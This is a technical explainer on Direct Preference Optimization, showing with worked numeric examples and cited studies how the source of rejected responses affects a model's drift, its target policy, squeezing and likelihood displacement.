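# How the choice of negative examples steers drift in preference optimization

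## Preference pairs, the reference policy and where rejected responses come from

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt and two responses, one marked as better, and training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Developers usually do this after pretraining on general text and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good answers to instructions. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a simpler way to do what reinforcement learning from human feedback already did. Open models trained with DPO include Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. Developers of the very best models probably use other methods today. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert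 calls DPO a path to a solid model and thinks most labs now have the resources for methods with higher peak performance.

Each preference pair includes a worse response, known as the *rejected* one. It can come from the model in training, an older version of that model, a smaller or larger model, or a dataset put online years ago. Half of what DPO does to a model is push probability away from the rejected response, so the source of that response plausibly affects where the model ends up and how quickly it gets there.

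### Policies and KL divergence

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. The product of the probabilities of the tokens in a response is the probability of the whole response given the prompt. The model can therefore be treated as a probability distribution over responses, which reinforcement learning calls a *policy* and writes as π. Whole-response probabilities are very small, so people use their natural logarithms, measured in nats. A 40-token response with a log-probability of −40 averages −1 per token, so a typical token had a probability of about 0.37.

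To compare two policies, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log [ P(y) / Q(y) ]

The sum runs over all responses y. It is zero when P and Q agree everywhere, and it grows when P gives substantial probability to responses that Q considers unlikely. If a model refused a borderline request 10% of the time before training and 50% of the time afterwards, and we count only "refuses" and "complies" as outcomes, the KL of the new policy from the old is 0.51 nats, while the KL of the old from the new is 0.37 nats. KL is not a true distance because the two directions differ, although Lambert acknowledges that "KL distance" is everyday shorthand for how much a model has changed.

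The optimization problem that DPO solves already includes a KL penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model scores responses, and training maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence of the policy from a *reference policy*, usually the SFT model with its weights frozen. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that the reward model is accurate only near the text it was trained on, and that without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

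### The DPO loss and its gradient

DPO drops the reward model and works on the pairs directly. For a prompt x with chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r, the loss is

L = −log σ( β · log [ π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ] − β · log [ π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ] )

averaged over all pairs. Here σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m), a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The formula looks worse than it is. Each logarithm is simply how far the response's log-probability has moved from its value under the reference. Subtract the rejected response's movement from the chosen one's, multiply by β, and the result is the *margin*, m. A bigger margin means a smaller loss.

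Training follows the slope of the loss downhill, and the slope (the gradient with respect to the model's weights) is

∇L = −β · σ(−m) · [ ∇log π(y_c|x) − ∇log π(y_r|x) ]

This follows from the chain rule, since the derivative of log σ(m) is σ(−m). The reference terms drop out of the bracket because the reference never changes. The factor σ(−m) is a weight between 0 and 1. It equals one half when the margin is zero and approaches zero as the margin grows, so a pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide gap hardly changes the model. The bracket contains one term that pushes the chosen response's probability up and another that pushes the rejected response's probability down. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) calls the weight "adaptive weighting" and the bracket "directional guidance".

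The reference policy appears only in the weight on each pair's gradient. It affects how long each pair keeps contributing to training, and therefore the combined update across the dataset. The direction of a single pair's gradient depends on the two responses and the current model.

### One pair in numbers

This example uses β = 0.1, a typical value, and a pair to which the reference gives log-probabilities of −40 (chosen) and −42 (rejected). Training starts with the policy equal to the reference. The cases below show that starting point and two states the policy might later reach.

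| | log π(chosen) | log π(rejected) | Margin | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −40 | −42 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Outcome A | −38 | −52 | 1.2 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Outcome B | −45 | −59 | 1.2 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

In outcome A, the chosen response has moved by +2 and the rejected one by −10, so the margin is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2. In outcome B, the movements are −5 and −17. The gap is again 12, so the margin, weight and loss are the same. But the chosen response has become about seven times as probable as it was in A and about 150 times less probable in B, where the lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair. Such a fall in the chosen response's probability is called *likelihood displacement*, and the loss does not rule it out.

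In one training run, reported in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026), more than 96% of the final margin came from making rejected responses less probable. Yuan trained a 4-billion-parameter model on questions about financial filings, using a DPO variant that averages log-probabilities per token and adds a term to keep the chosen response probable. By the end, the typical token of a rejected response was about a million times less probable than under the reference. The rejected responses were easy to distinguish from the chosen ones, since most were good answers with the numbers and dates removed, so this result may be closer to the extreme than to the average.

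With a larger β, each pair's weight shrinks at a smaller gap between the changes in the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities relative to the reference, and the policy stays closer to the reference. The weight falls below 0.05 at a margin of about 3, which takes a gap of 30 nats when β = 0.1 and 6 nats when β = 0.5.

If the rejected response instead comes from an unrelated model, in a style so unlikely under the reference that its log-probability is −150, the margin at the first step is still zero, because policy and reference are still the same model, and the weight is still one half. Only the push-down term changes. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, reach the same conclusion in a simplified model of DPO with the chosen responses held fixed, where the source of the rejected responses affects training only through the difference between the features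 of the chosen and the rejected text. Later in training, the source also affects how quickly the margins grow, and so how fast the weights decay.

### The policy, the reference and the sampler

In the original recipe, Rafailov and colleagues sample both responses in each pair from the SFT model and have people label which is chosen and which is rejected. The same SFT model is then the reference and the starting point for training. For people reusing public datasets written by models they don't have, they suggest first fine-tuning on the chosen responses and using the result as the reference, to narrow the mismatch between the reference and the model that wrote the data.

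The reference policy, the chosen responses and the rejected responses can easily come from different models. Cai and colleagues first train a "student" model to imitate answers from a "teacher", GPT-4o, on coding problems, and use the resulting student as both the starting policy and the reference. The chosen responses are further GPT-4o answers. The rejected responses come from whichever model the experiment calls for, with everything else held fixed. Many comparisons also change the source of the chosen responses, which makes it hard to tell what the rejected ones contributed. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give the chosen and rejected responses separate probability distributions and use these to derive a formula for the target policy of training.

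Researchers usually describe a source as on-policy or off-policy, but they define the terms differently. In strict reinforcement-learning usage, as the RLHF Book's *Definitions* explains, on-policy data comes from exactly the current form of the model, so nearly all DPO data is off-policy after the first update. Preference-tuning papers use the term more loosely for anything sampled from the model as it stood just before preference training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), keeps "offline" as a separate term for fixed datasets and extends "on-policy" to samples from the model's previous steps. The preference-tuning sense is the practical one for DPO. Text from the model now in training is on-policy, and everything else is off-policy. If training runs in rounds (*iterative DPO*), the on-policy text is refreshed each round.

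An older version of the same model is then off-policy too, even if its answers are hard to distinguish from the current model's. A graded measure, the *reference likelihood*, helps by putting text from any source on one scale. It is the probability of a response under the reference policy, usually given as an average log-probability per token.

### Who writes the rejected response, and who says it is worse

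Choosing where responses come from and choosing how to label them are separate decisions, a distinction emphasized in *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of safety training. A *judge* (a person, a reward model or another language model) can compare two responses and pick one, or a *rule* can set the label in advance based on the source of each response, such as "teacher beats student" or "larger model beats smaller". *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) starts from the recipe for the open model Tülu 3 and replaces its GPT-4o judge, which cost roughly $10,000, with the size rule.

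| Source of rejected response | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | *More is Less* (Wang and colleagues): several answers from the model itself | Judge: a reward model takes the best and the worst |
| Earlier version | Temporal self-rewarding (Wang and colleagues): answers from the initial model | Judge: the current model scores them |
| Weaker model | Geng and colleagues: a 1.5B model's answers against a 3B model's, to train an 8B model | Rule: larger beats smaller |
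| Stronger model | Tülu 3: lower-scoring answers from a pool with 70B-class models, to train an 8B model | Judge: GPT-4o |
| Unrelated model | Cai and colleagues: a small Llama's answers, to train a 14B Qwen | Rule: teacher wins, with a correctness check |
| Fixed dataset | UltraFeedback: four answers per prompt from a pool of 17 models | Judge: AI ratings |

Some of these rows are less clear-cut in practice. In temporal self-rewarding, for instance, the initial model and the current model each write seven answers to every prompt. The initial model's worst answer becomes the rejected one only if it scores below the current model's worst. Otherwise the rejected answer comes from the current model, so a dataset of "old" negatives may contain many new ones.

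Rules are easy to apply, but they sometimes mislabel pairs because a small model can write the better answer. Cai and colleagues guard against this by running the code, so that every chosen answer passes its tests and every rejected one fails at least one. Even when the labels are correct, if the chosen response always comes from one model and the rejected one always from another, every habit that distinguishes the two models, down to punctuation, also predicts the label. In *More is Less*, a simple linear classifier easily separated GPT-4o's chosen responses from the rejected responses written by the model being trained, and the DPO loss on those pairs dropped to nearly zero within the first few steps. Each pair's weight equals 1 − e^(−loss), so by then those pairs had almost no effect on training. When a reward model picked both responses from the trained model's own output, the loss fell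 slowly.

### What drift is and how to measure it

*Drift* is the change in a model's behaviour from its starting point. Its direction refers to which behaviours become more or less likely, and its speed refers to how much behaviour changes per training step or round. Two runs can drift equally far and end up with quite different behaviour.

Geng and colleagues studied the direction of drift using a behaviour that can be counted, the number of bold section headings in an answer. They started with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that wrote 5.9 headings per answer on average and trained it with DPO on answers with set numbers of headings. Preferring three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, with the model making nearly every word a heading. Preferring two over three lowered it to 1.1. When both responses had three headings, the average barely moved, to 6.1. The chosen responses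 had three headings in the runs that produced 81.1 and 6.1, and only the number in the rejected responses differed. Training the model simply to imitate three-heading answers lowered the average to 4.4. This is a toy behaviour, and one where the pair differs in a single obvious way.

Most behaviour is harder to count, and researchers rely on several measures.

**KL from the starting model** is the most general measure of drift, though it gives only the size of a change and not its direction. It is estimated by sampling responses from the trained model, scoring them under both models and averaging the difference in log-probability. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from the same course, gives the few lines of code needed. The lecture also cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which KL, measured on the new task alone, predicted how much a model forgot of its older tasks (R² of 0.96). That work compared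 reinforcement learning with SFT, so it may not carry over to DPO. A KL figure is hard to interpret without knowing its unit and the prompts used to measure it. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) estimates KL separately on prompts about ethics, toxicity and unfamiliar questions, and warns that small per-token differences add up, so that 0.02 nats per token becomes 20 nats over a thousand-token answer.

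**Log-probabilities of held-out responses** show the direction of drift, but only for the responses that were held out. In Yuan's run, the log-probability of correct answers fell by 0.15 nats per token on a task of extracting facts from filings and by 1.47 on a task of sorting queries into categories. The second drop made each token of a correct answer less than a quarter as probable, on average. Log-probabilities on the training pairs are also useful. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) reports that, in 16 DPO runs with a tool-using agent, whether the chosen response had gained probability since the start of training was a better guide to picking a good checkpoint than the margin. Outcomes A and B above show a possible reason.

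The remaining measures are based on what the model writes. **Length** is the easiest to measure, and it can change a lot between rounds. SPIN, one of the baselines for temporal self-rewarding, treats dataset answers as chosen and the current model's answers as rejected. Its average answer length on the AlpacaEval test went from 1,324 to 1,712 after one round, then to 1,150 after the next. **Refusal rate** is the share of prompts that a model declines to answer. Safety papers often report its rough opposite, the attack success rate. *More is Less* defines this as the share of 100 harmful requests for which GPT-4o gave the model's answer the worst harm score. **Win rate** is how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed competitor's, so it depends on the judge's tastes. It can also miss changes in length. SPIN's win rate fell steadily over the same rounds, from 6.0% to 5.3% to 4.7%,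 while its answers got longer and then shorter.

Benchmark scores measure how a model has changed even less directly, because gains and losses can offset each other. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions in many equivalent wordings. Switching on the reasoning mode of Qwen3 models changed their accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by only 3 points. But the models became more likely to answer correctly on 25% of the questions and less likely on 32%. The experiment changed the mode, not the training, but averaging can hide the effects of training in the same way.

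Scores can also make drift look worse than it is. Partway through Yuan's run, accuracy on the extraction task appeared to fall to 62%. The model had started writing "Item 1" where the answer key had "1", or the reverse, and a scorer that accepted both forms measured 99% accuracy. The model could still find the answers but had drifted in how it wrote them.

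## Theory of one training round: which policy the pairs point to

A round of DPO training moves the model toward the policy that minimizes the DPO loss, even if the developer stops long before it gets there. Theoretical results seem to contradict each other on whether that policy depends on the rejected responses. Under one set of assumptions, the source of the rejected responses appears as a denominator in the formula for the policy, while under another it has no effect. Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how each pair gets its label.

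### The ratio formula

Take a single prompt, and suppose the chosen response comes from a distribution π_c and the rejected one, independently, from a distribution π_r. Pick any two specific responses, a and b. They can turn up in the data with a chosen and b rejected, which has probability π_c(a)·π_r(b), or the other way round, which has probability π_c(b)·π_r(a). So the odds that a is the chosen one are

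odds(a over b) = [π_c(a) / π_r(a)] ÷ [π_c(b) / π_r(b)]

For these two responses, the DPO loss is an ordinary logistic regression loss with the margin as the predicted log-odds, so it is lowest when the margin equals the true log-odds. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) expresses this optimum in terms of probabilities, where the policy's ratio of a to b equals the true odds to the power 1/β, times the reference's ratio.

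Every pair of responses sets a condition like this, and in general the conditions could conflict. Here they don't, because the odds split neatly into a factor for a and a factor for b. One policy meets all of them:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [π_c(y) / π_r(y)]^(1/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Work out the right-hand side for each response, then divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1. Pan and colleagues prove the formula by differentiating the loss, with no assumption about how people or models form preferences. They also show that the same policy minimizes

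KL(π‖π_c) − KL(π‖π_r) + β · KL(π‖π_ref)

which may be the easier version to remember. Training draws the policy towards the chosen source and away from the rejected source, while the β term holds it near the reference.

### The same chosen answers with three rejected sources

Suppose a model's answers to a prompt are concise, verbose or wrong, and the reference produces them in shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The chosen answers have shares of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so they are more accurate than the reference's but verbose twice as often. In this example, β = 1 and only the source of the rejected answers changes.

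| Source of rejected answers | Its shares (concise, verbose, wrong) | Policy at the minimum | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference itself | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.22 |
| A terse older model | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.10, 0.86, 0.05 | 0.68 |
| A verbose other model | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 0.08 |

For the older model, the chosen-to-rejected ratios are 0.5, 6 and 0.33. Multiplying by the reference's shares gives 0.2, 1.8 and 0.1, and dividing by their sum of 2.1 gives the policy in the table. Verbose answers are six times as common among the chosen as among the rejected, so their share rises from 0.30 to 0.86. When the verbose model supplies the rejected answers, verbose answers are equally common on both sides. The pairs then don't favor verbosity, and its share falls slightly, from 0.30 to 0.29. The chosen data are identical in every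 row, but the share of verbose answers doubles, nearly triples or falls slightly depending on the source of the rejected answers. The distance the policy moves from the reference also varies, by a factor of about eight.

A smaller β amplifies these effects; at β = 0.1, the ratios are raised to the tenth power. Rejecting the reference's own answers then leads to a policy that is verbose more than 99.9% of the time, and rejecting the verbose model's answers leads to one that is concise almost 99% of the time. Real training runs stop well short of these extremes, but the loss does decrease in these directions.

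Pan and colleagues instead conclude from their formula that the chosen responses matter most. When β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference, the final policy is exactly the chosen distribution, as in the top row, so it seems unreasonable to expect a policy much better than the chosen data. They add that two rejected sources can differ a lot without consequence if they differ only on responses that the chosen source rarely produces.

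Both points have limits. The top row is a special case, and elsewhere the policy can overshoot the chosen data. If the reference is wrong 30% of the time, the chosen source 40% and the rejected source 60%, then at β = 1 the formula gives a policy that is wrong 16% of the time, better than all three. The size rule of Geng and colleagues requires something like this to work, since it involves training an 8B model on the answers of two smaller ones. The point about responses that the chosen source rarely writes fails if the rejected source writes them even less often. If the chosen source writes some odd response 1% of the time and the rejected source 0.1%, the ratio is ten and the response gains probability.

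The formula also runs backwards. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, assume that the chosen responses come from the reference and ask which rejected source would lead DPO to a given target policy π*. Their answer, which they derive separately, is

π_r(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [π_ref(y) / π*(y)]^β

The reference has to lie between the target and the rejected source in log-probabilities. Won and colleagues checked this on synthetic data. They drew a random reference policy, made the target a sharper or flatter version of it, and placed the reference exactly halfway between target and rejected source by their choice of the rejected source. DPO recovered the target and came closer to it than four other losses.

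If training runs to convergence at β = 1, halving the share of wrong answers in the example above from 30% to 15%, while the concise and verbose shares rise to 50% and 35%, would require a rejected source that is wrong 51% of the time. At β = 0.1, the rejected source would need to be wrong only 32% of the time, which is barely worse than the reference.

With old-policy negatives, the rejected responses come from an earlier version of the model. If the chosen responses come from the reference, the target continues in the direction the model moved between that version and the reference. It extends every change between the two, including unintended ones.

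### When the sampler drops out

Suppose one model or a mixture of models (the *sampler*) writes both responses and a judge labels them. The standard theory assumes the judge follows the *Bradley–Terry model*, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. Each response y has a score r(y), and the judge prefers a to b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)). A response wins 73% of the time if it scores one point higher and 88% if it scores two points higher.

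The log-odds that a beats b are then r(a) − r(b), whoever wrote them. Repeating the argument for the ratio formula gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β )

and the sampler has vanished. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, set this out as an ideal solution of both DPO and the reinforcement-learning problem behind it. The sampler still decides how often each pair appears, and so how heavily each pair counts in the loss. But when one policy can satisfy every pair at once, the weights make no difference.

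Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that DPO's solution is the same for all samplers that give every response some probability if, and only if, the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The "only if" half has a short proof. If a sampler almost always produces the same two responses, the solution must match the judge's preference on that pair. A solution that is the same for every sampler must therefore match the judge's preference on every pair, and a policy that does this supplies the Bradley–Terry scores.

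When a judge labels two draws from the same sampler, a response that the sampler writes often appears often among both the chosen and the rejected responses, so its frequency cancels from the ratio formula. The result is only an approximation, because the chosen and rejected responses are no longer independent. Suppose there are two possible answers, the sampler writes each half the time, and the judge picks the better one 75% of the time. At β = 1, the true solution multiplies the better answer's odds by 3, while plugging the overall chosen and rejected shares into the ratio formula gives 2.8. Pan and colleagues accordingly say only that their formula agrees with the standard solution "in certain cases".

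### What breaks the invariance

**Rule-assigned labels** are the clearest exception, and the ratio formula applies to them most directly. Under a rule such as "teacher beats student", the sources determine the odds. In the example above, a verbose answer beats a concise one by 12 to 1 when the terse older model writes the rejected answers, but loses by 2 to 3 when the verbose model writes them. Changing the rejected source is therefore equivalent to switching to a judge with different preferences.

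A given long answer may appear only once in a dataset, so it is either always chosen or always rejected. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that the best log-odds are infinite when one response is certain to win. Widening the margin then always lowers the loss a little further, so β no longer fixes an end point. Where the policy stops depends on the number of steps, the learning rate and the shrinking weights on pairs it already separates.

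**Preferences that don't fit Bradley–Terry** break the invariance even when the judge is careful. Under Bradley–Terry, log-odds add, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. A judge who picks A over C only 80% of the time still ranks the three quite consistently, but no set of scores reproduces all three percentages. Wills and colleagues measure this mismatch by summing the log-odds around triangles of responses, which always gives zero under Bradley–Terry. They use this sum to bound the loss that DPO cannot remove, and show that a bigger model doesn't help, because the limit comes from representing preferences as scores.

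When preferences are cyclic, the sampler can determine which response ranks highest. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time. Chen and colleagues show that the DPO solution matches each response's average win rate against opponents drawn from the sampler. If the sampler mostly produces B, A therefore ranks highest because it usually beats B. Likewise, B ranks highest if the sampler mostly produces C, and C ranks highest if it mostly produces A. More data would not help, because this is the solution with unlimited data.

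They also find that when preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, shifting the sampler slightly towards a uniform distribution, or towards the response that currently scores lowest, makes the solution less extreme. This result covers only small shifts and is clearest when the gaps between scores are already large. Such effects can build up over repeated rounds, where each policy becomes the next sampler.

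**Limited coverage** leaves part of the policy undetermined. Kim and colleagues show that a policy can minimize the DPO loss while giving any probability to responses that never appear in the data, as long as the responses that do appear keep their relative probabilities. Suppose the model in the example can also refuse, but no refusal appears in any pair. A policy that refuses 90% of the time and splits the rest 3 : 6 : 1 has the same loss as one that almost never refuses and splits its answers the same way. According to a matching theorem by Pan and colleagues, if each response has its own independent parameter, a DPO step doesn't update the parameter of a response missing from the data, however good that response is. Real networks share parameters between responses, so training still changes the probabilities of missing responses, but the loss doesn't control how.

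DPO can also do worse when the training pairs rarely compare some of the responses. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) includes a test with three responses and Bradley–Terry labels. The sampler produces the best response 93% of the time and the others 4% and 3%, so only about one pair in 400 compares the two weaker responses. DPO does worse in this test than two methods designed to resist over-optimization.

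**A policy that can't represent the solution** is another exception, which applies to every real network. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest available policy, and that which policy is closest depends on how many times each pair appears. Its example has three responses with true scores of 2, 3 and 1, and a model with a single adjustable parameter. Increasing the parameter makes the middling response more likely and the best one less likely, while the probability of the worst stays between the two.

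With equal starting probabilities and β = 5, training only on comparisons of the middling response with the worst raises the parameter, because the middling response wins most of them. The probability of the best response falls from 33% to 27%, and the average score drops from 2.00 to 1.94. If the data instead compare the middling response with the best, the parameter goes down and the average score rises to about 2.03. The labels are Bradley–Terry in both cases, and only the pairing differs. A one-parameter model is far simpler than a language model, so experiments are needed to show how much a network with billions of parameters suffers from this.

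Few training runs reach the minimum, so the effect of individual steps matters too. Kim and colleagues work out what one small gradient step does to a response, again ignoring shared parameters. The response gains probability if it wins more often against its opponents in the data than the current model predicts, and loses probability if it wins less often. Pan and colleagues prove the same. The change is proportional to the gap between the observed and predicted win rates and to how often the response appears.

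At the start of training every margin is zero, so the model predicts a 50% win rate for each answer in every pair. A middling answer wins most of its comparisons in a run that pairs it with weak opponents and loses most in a run that pairs it with strong ones, so its probability at first rises in the former and falls in the latter. If the judge's preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model, coverage is complete and training runs long enough, both runs end at the same policy. If the developer stops early, the answer will be more probable than at the start in one run and less probable in the other.

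### Fresh on-policy negatives and supervised training

Pan and colleagues have one more theorem, for the case where the chosen responses stay fixed and the rejected ones come fresh from the current policy at every step. For small β, the DPO gradient is then approximately the gradient of

(β/2) · [ SFT loss on the chosen responses + (β/2) · KL(π‖π_ref) ]

The model mostly imitates the chosen responses, with a weak pull back to the reference model. In the paper's experiments, the two kinds of training gave nearly the same scores.

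The reason is a cancellation. At the start every pair has a weight of one half, so the average push from the rejected side is proportional to the average of ∇log π(y) over responses that the policy itself writes. That average is zero:

Σ π(y) · ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

Suppose each kind of answer in the example has one adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into the shares 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Pushing down a concise answer lowers the concise score by 0.6 units, while pushing down either of the other kinds raises it by 0.4. The policy writes concise answers 40% of the time, so the average effect on the concise score is 0.4 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0. Training pushes down common answers more often, but they also gain probability whenever it pushes down a different answer. These effects cancel only on average, so noise remains because each sample still moves the model.

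Later in the run the weights are no longer equal. A rejected response that has gained probability relative to the reference gets a slightly heavier weight, and the average of these differences is the KL term. The approximation treats the weight as a linear function of the margin, which is fine near zero but gets worse as margins grow. At a margin of 3, it gives a weight of −0.25, while the true value is about 0.05.

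The cancellation also depends on sampling the rejected responses from the current policy. In the softmax example, the average push from the rejected side on a kind of answer is its share under the current policy minus its share among the rejected responses. Suppose the developer samples the rejected responses once, before training, and the policy then drifts from 30% to 45% verbose. The old samples are still 30% verbose, so the rejected side now pushes verbosity up by 0.15 units, and it would amplify any other drift in the same way.

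The end points differ just as sharply. For the example's chosen data and β = 0.1, the ratio formula gives a policy that is more than 99.9% verbose if the negatives are sampled once from the reference. If the negatives always come from the current policy, π_r equals π, and solving the formula for π gives shares of about 0.31, 0.57 and 0.11, which are close to the chosen data.

Few recipes use unfiltered samples, however. When a developer draws several responses and rejects the worst, the rejected response is no longer a fair sample of the policy's output. If 30% of the model's answers are wrong and the judge always ranks a wrong answer last, the rejected answer is wrong 51% of the time with two samples, 76% with four and 94% with eight. With four, the average push on wrong answers at the first step is 0.30 − 0.76, or −0.46 units, where unfiltered samples would give zero. The rejected responses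 now push the policy away from whatever the judge ranks last. If the judge also marks down blunt answers or refusals, training pushes those down too.

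## Single updates: where probability goes when a response is pushed down

Probabilities sum to 1, so when training lowers the probability of a rejected response, other responses gain what it loses. Which responses gain depends largely on how probable the rejected response was before the update, and therefore on which model wrote it. The DPO loss doesn't determine where the probability goes.

### One downward step on four responses

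Suppose a model can give only four responses to a prompt, A to D, with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. A softmax computes these from four adjustable scores, or *logits*, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. One gradient step of size 1 that lowers the log-probability of a rejected response adds each response's current probability to its logit, and also subtracts 1 from the rejected response's logit.

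| Rejected response | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| D, at 1% | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| B, at 20% | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| A, at 70% | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

When training pushes down D, D's probability falls by less than 0.01, but A's rises by 0.10. Nearly all of that increase comes from B and C, which were not rejected. When training pushes down A, the probabilities of B, C and D all rise.

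This happens because the logits rise unevenly. If the step only lowered D's logit, the probabilities of A, B and C would each grow by 0.6%. But it also raises A's logit by 0.70 and C's by only 0.09, so A gains probability relative to the others.

*F-GRPO* (2026) sets out the standard formula for how small changes in logits change the probabilities. Applied here, it shows that an alternative with probability p_i gains only if

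p_i > Σ p_j² − p_r

where p_r is the probability of the rejected response and the sum runs over all four. In the example the sum is 0.54. Rejecting D puts the bar at 0.53, which only A clears, while rejecting A puts it below zero. The bar is higher when the rejected response is less likely. It is also higher when the model already concentrates its probability on a few responses, because squaring favours large numbers.

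With unfiltered samples from the current model, the effects of small steps still cancel on average. A response from another model, or from a much older version of the same model, is more likely to be one the current model seldom writes, like D. Pushing down such a rare response removes little unwanted behaviour and strengthens whatever the model already does most.

So far the example leaves out the chosen response. Its upward step lowers each response's logit by that response's probability and adds 1 to the chosen logit. In a single softmax, these decreases exactly cancel the increases from pushing the rejected response down, so the chosen logit goes up by 1, the rejected logit goes down by 1, and the others don't change. With B chosen and D rejected, the probabilities become 0.52, 0.41, 0.07 and 0.003, so the most likely response loses probability.

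A language model, however, applies a softmax at every token. Once two responses differ in a word, they continue from different prefixes, so the upward and downward steps act on different softmaxes and no longer cancel. The downward step then affects other text through the weights that all prefixes share.

### Squeezing in language models

Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the *squeezing effect* in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They proved that, for a simple classifier with a softmax output, a downward push always lowers the probability of the rejected label and raises that of the most probable other label. They also write that likely labels tend to gain probability and unlikely ones to lose it, and that the effect tends to be stronger when the rejected label is already improbable.

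To look for it in language models, they fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from public preference datasets, then ran DPO on the datasets' own pairs. For 500 prompts, they tracked the probability of the chosen and rejected responses, rephrasings of each, and various other texts. Almost all of these probabilities fell, including those of the chosen responses. To find where the probability went, they added up the log-probabilities of the model's top-rated token at each position in the chosen response. This total rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the data). Even training the model directly to imitate the chosen responses raised their log-probability by less, from −130 to −90.

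The tokens a model rates most likely don't necessarily form a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training. They also suggest that squeezing is one reason on-policy DPO often beats off-policy DPO, although the runs described here were all off-policy.

Their remedy was to include the rejected responses in the SFT data alongside the chosen ones, to raise their likelihood before DPO began. The resulting model was slightly worse before DPO, winning 47% of comparisons against the usual recipe with ChatGPT as judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude. Both recipes used the same preference pairs, so this supports the idea that a rejected response's likelihood matters apart from its content. But the extra SFT also changed the starting policy, and presumably the reference model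 too.

Ren now attributes squeezing to pushing down the wrong things rather than to pushing down in general. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) blames "improperly applied gradient ascent" and extends the analysis to reinforcement learning. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which covers models that take images as well as text, traces the problem to "easy negatives". The loss on pairs with easy negatives is already small, and each pair's weight has shrunk, but often not by enough to stop training from pushing the rejected response down further.

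### Likelihood displacement and similar pairs

Squeezing concerns unlikely rejected responses, but a rejected response can also cause problems by resembling the chosen one. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named likelihood displacement, which they measure by the drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They call it benign if the probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

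The simplest experiments used one prompt and single-token answers. Each model first went through SFT on the preferred answers. When OLMo-1B was then trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" replaced it. Earlier work had attributed displacement to long responses, multiple examples or limited model capacity, but it occurred here without any of them.

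The four-response softmax can't reproduce this, because each of its responses has its own logit. A network instead computes every token's logit from a shared *hidden state*, a list of numbers representing the text so far. To get a token's logit, it multiplies the hidden state by the token's *unembedding*, another list of numbers. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's.

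Suppose the unembeddings are (1, 0) for "No", (1, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −1) for "Yes". Subtracting "Never" from "No" cancels the first coordinate, which they share, and leaves (0, −1). Moving the hidden state by (0, −1) leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 1. If the model has only these three tokens, a small step in this direction lowers the probability of "No" whenever "Yes" is more probable than "Never".

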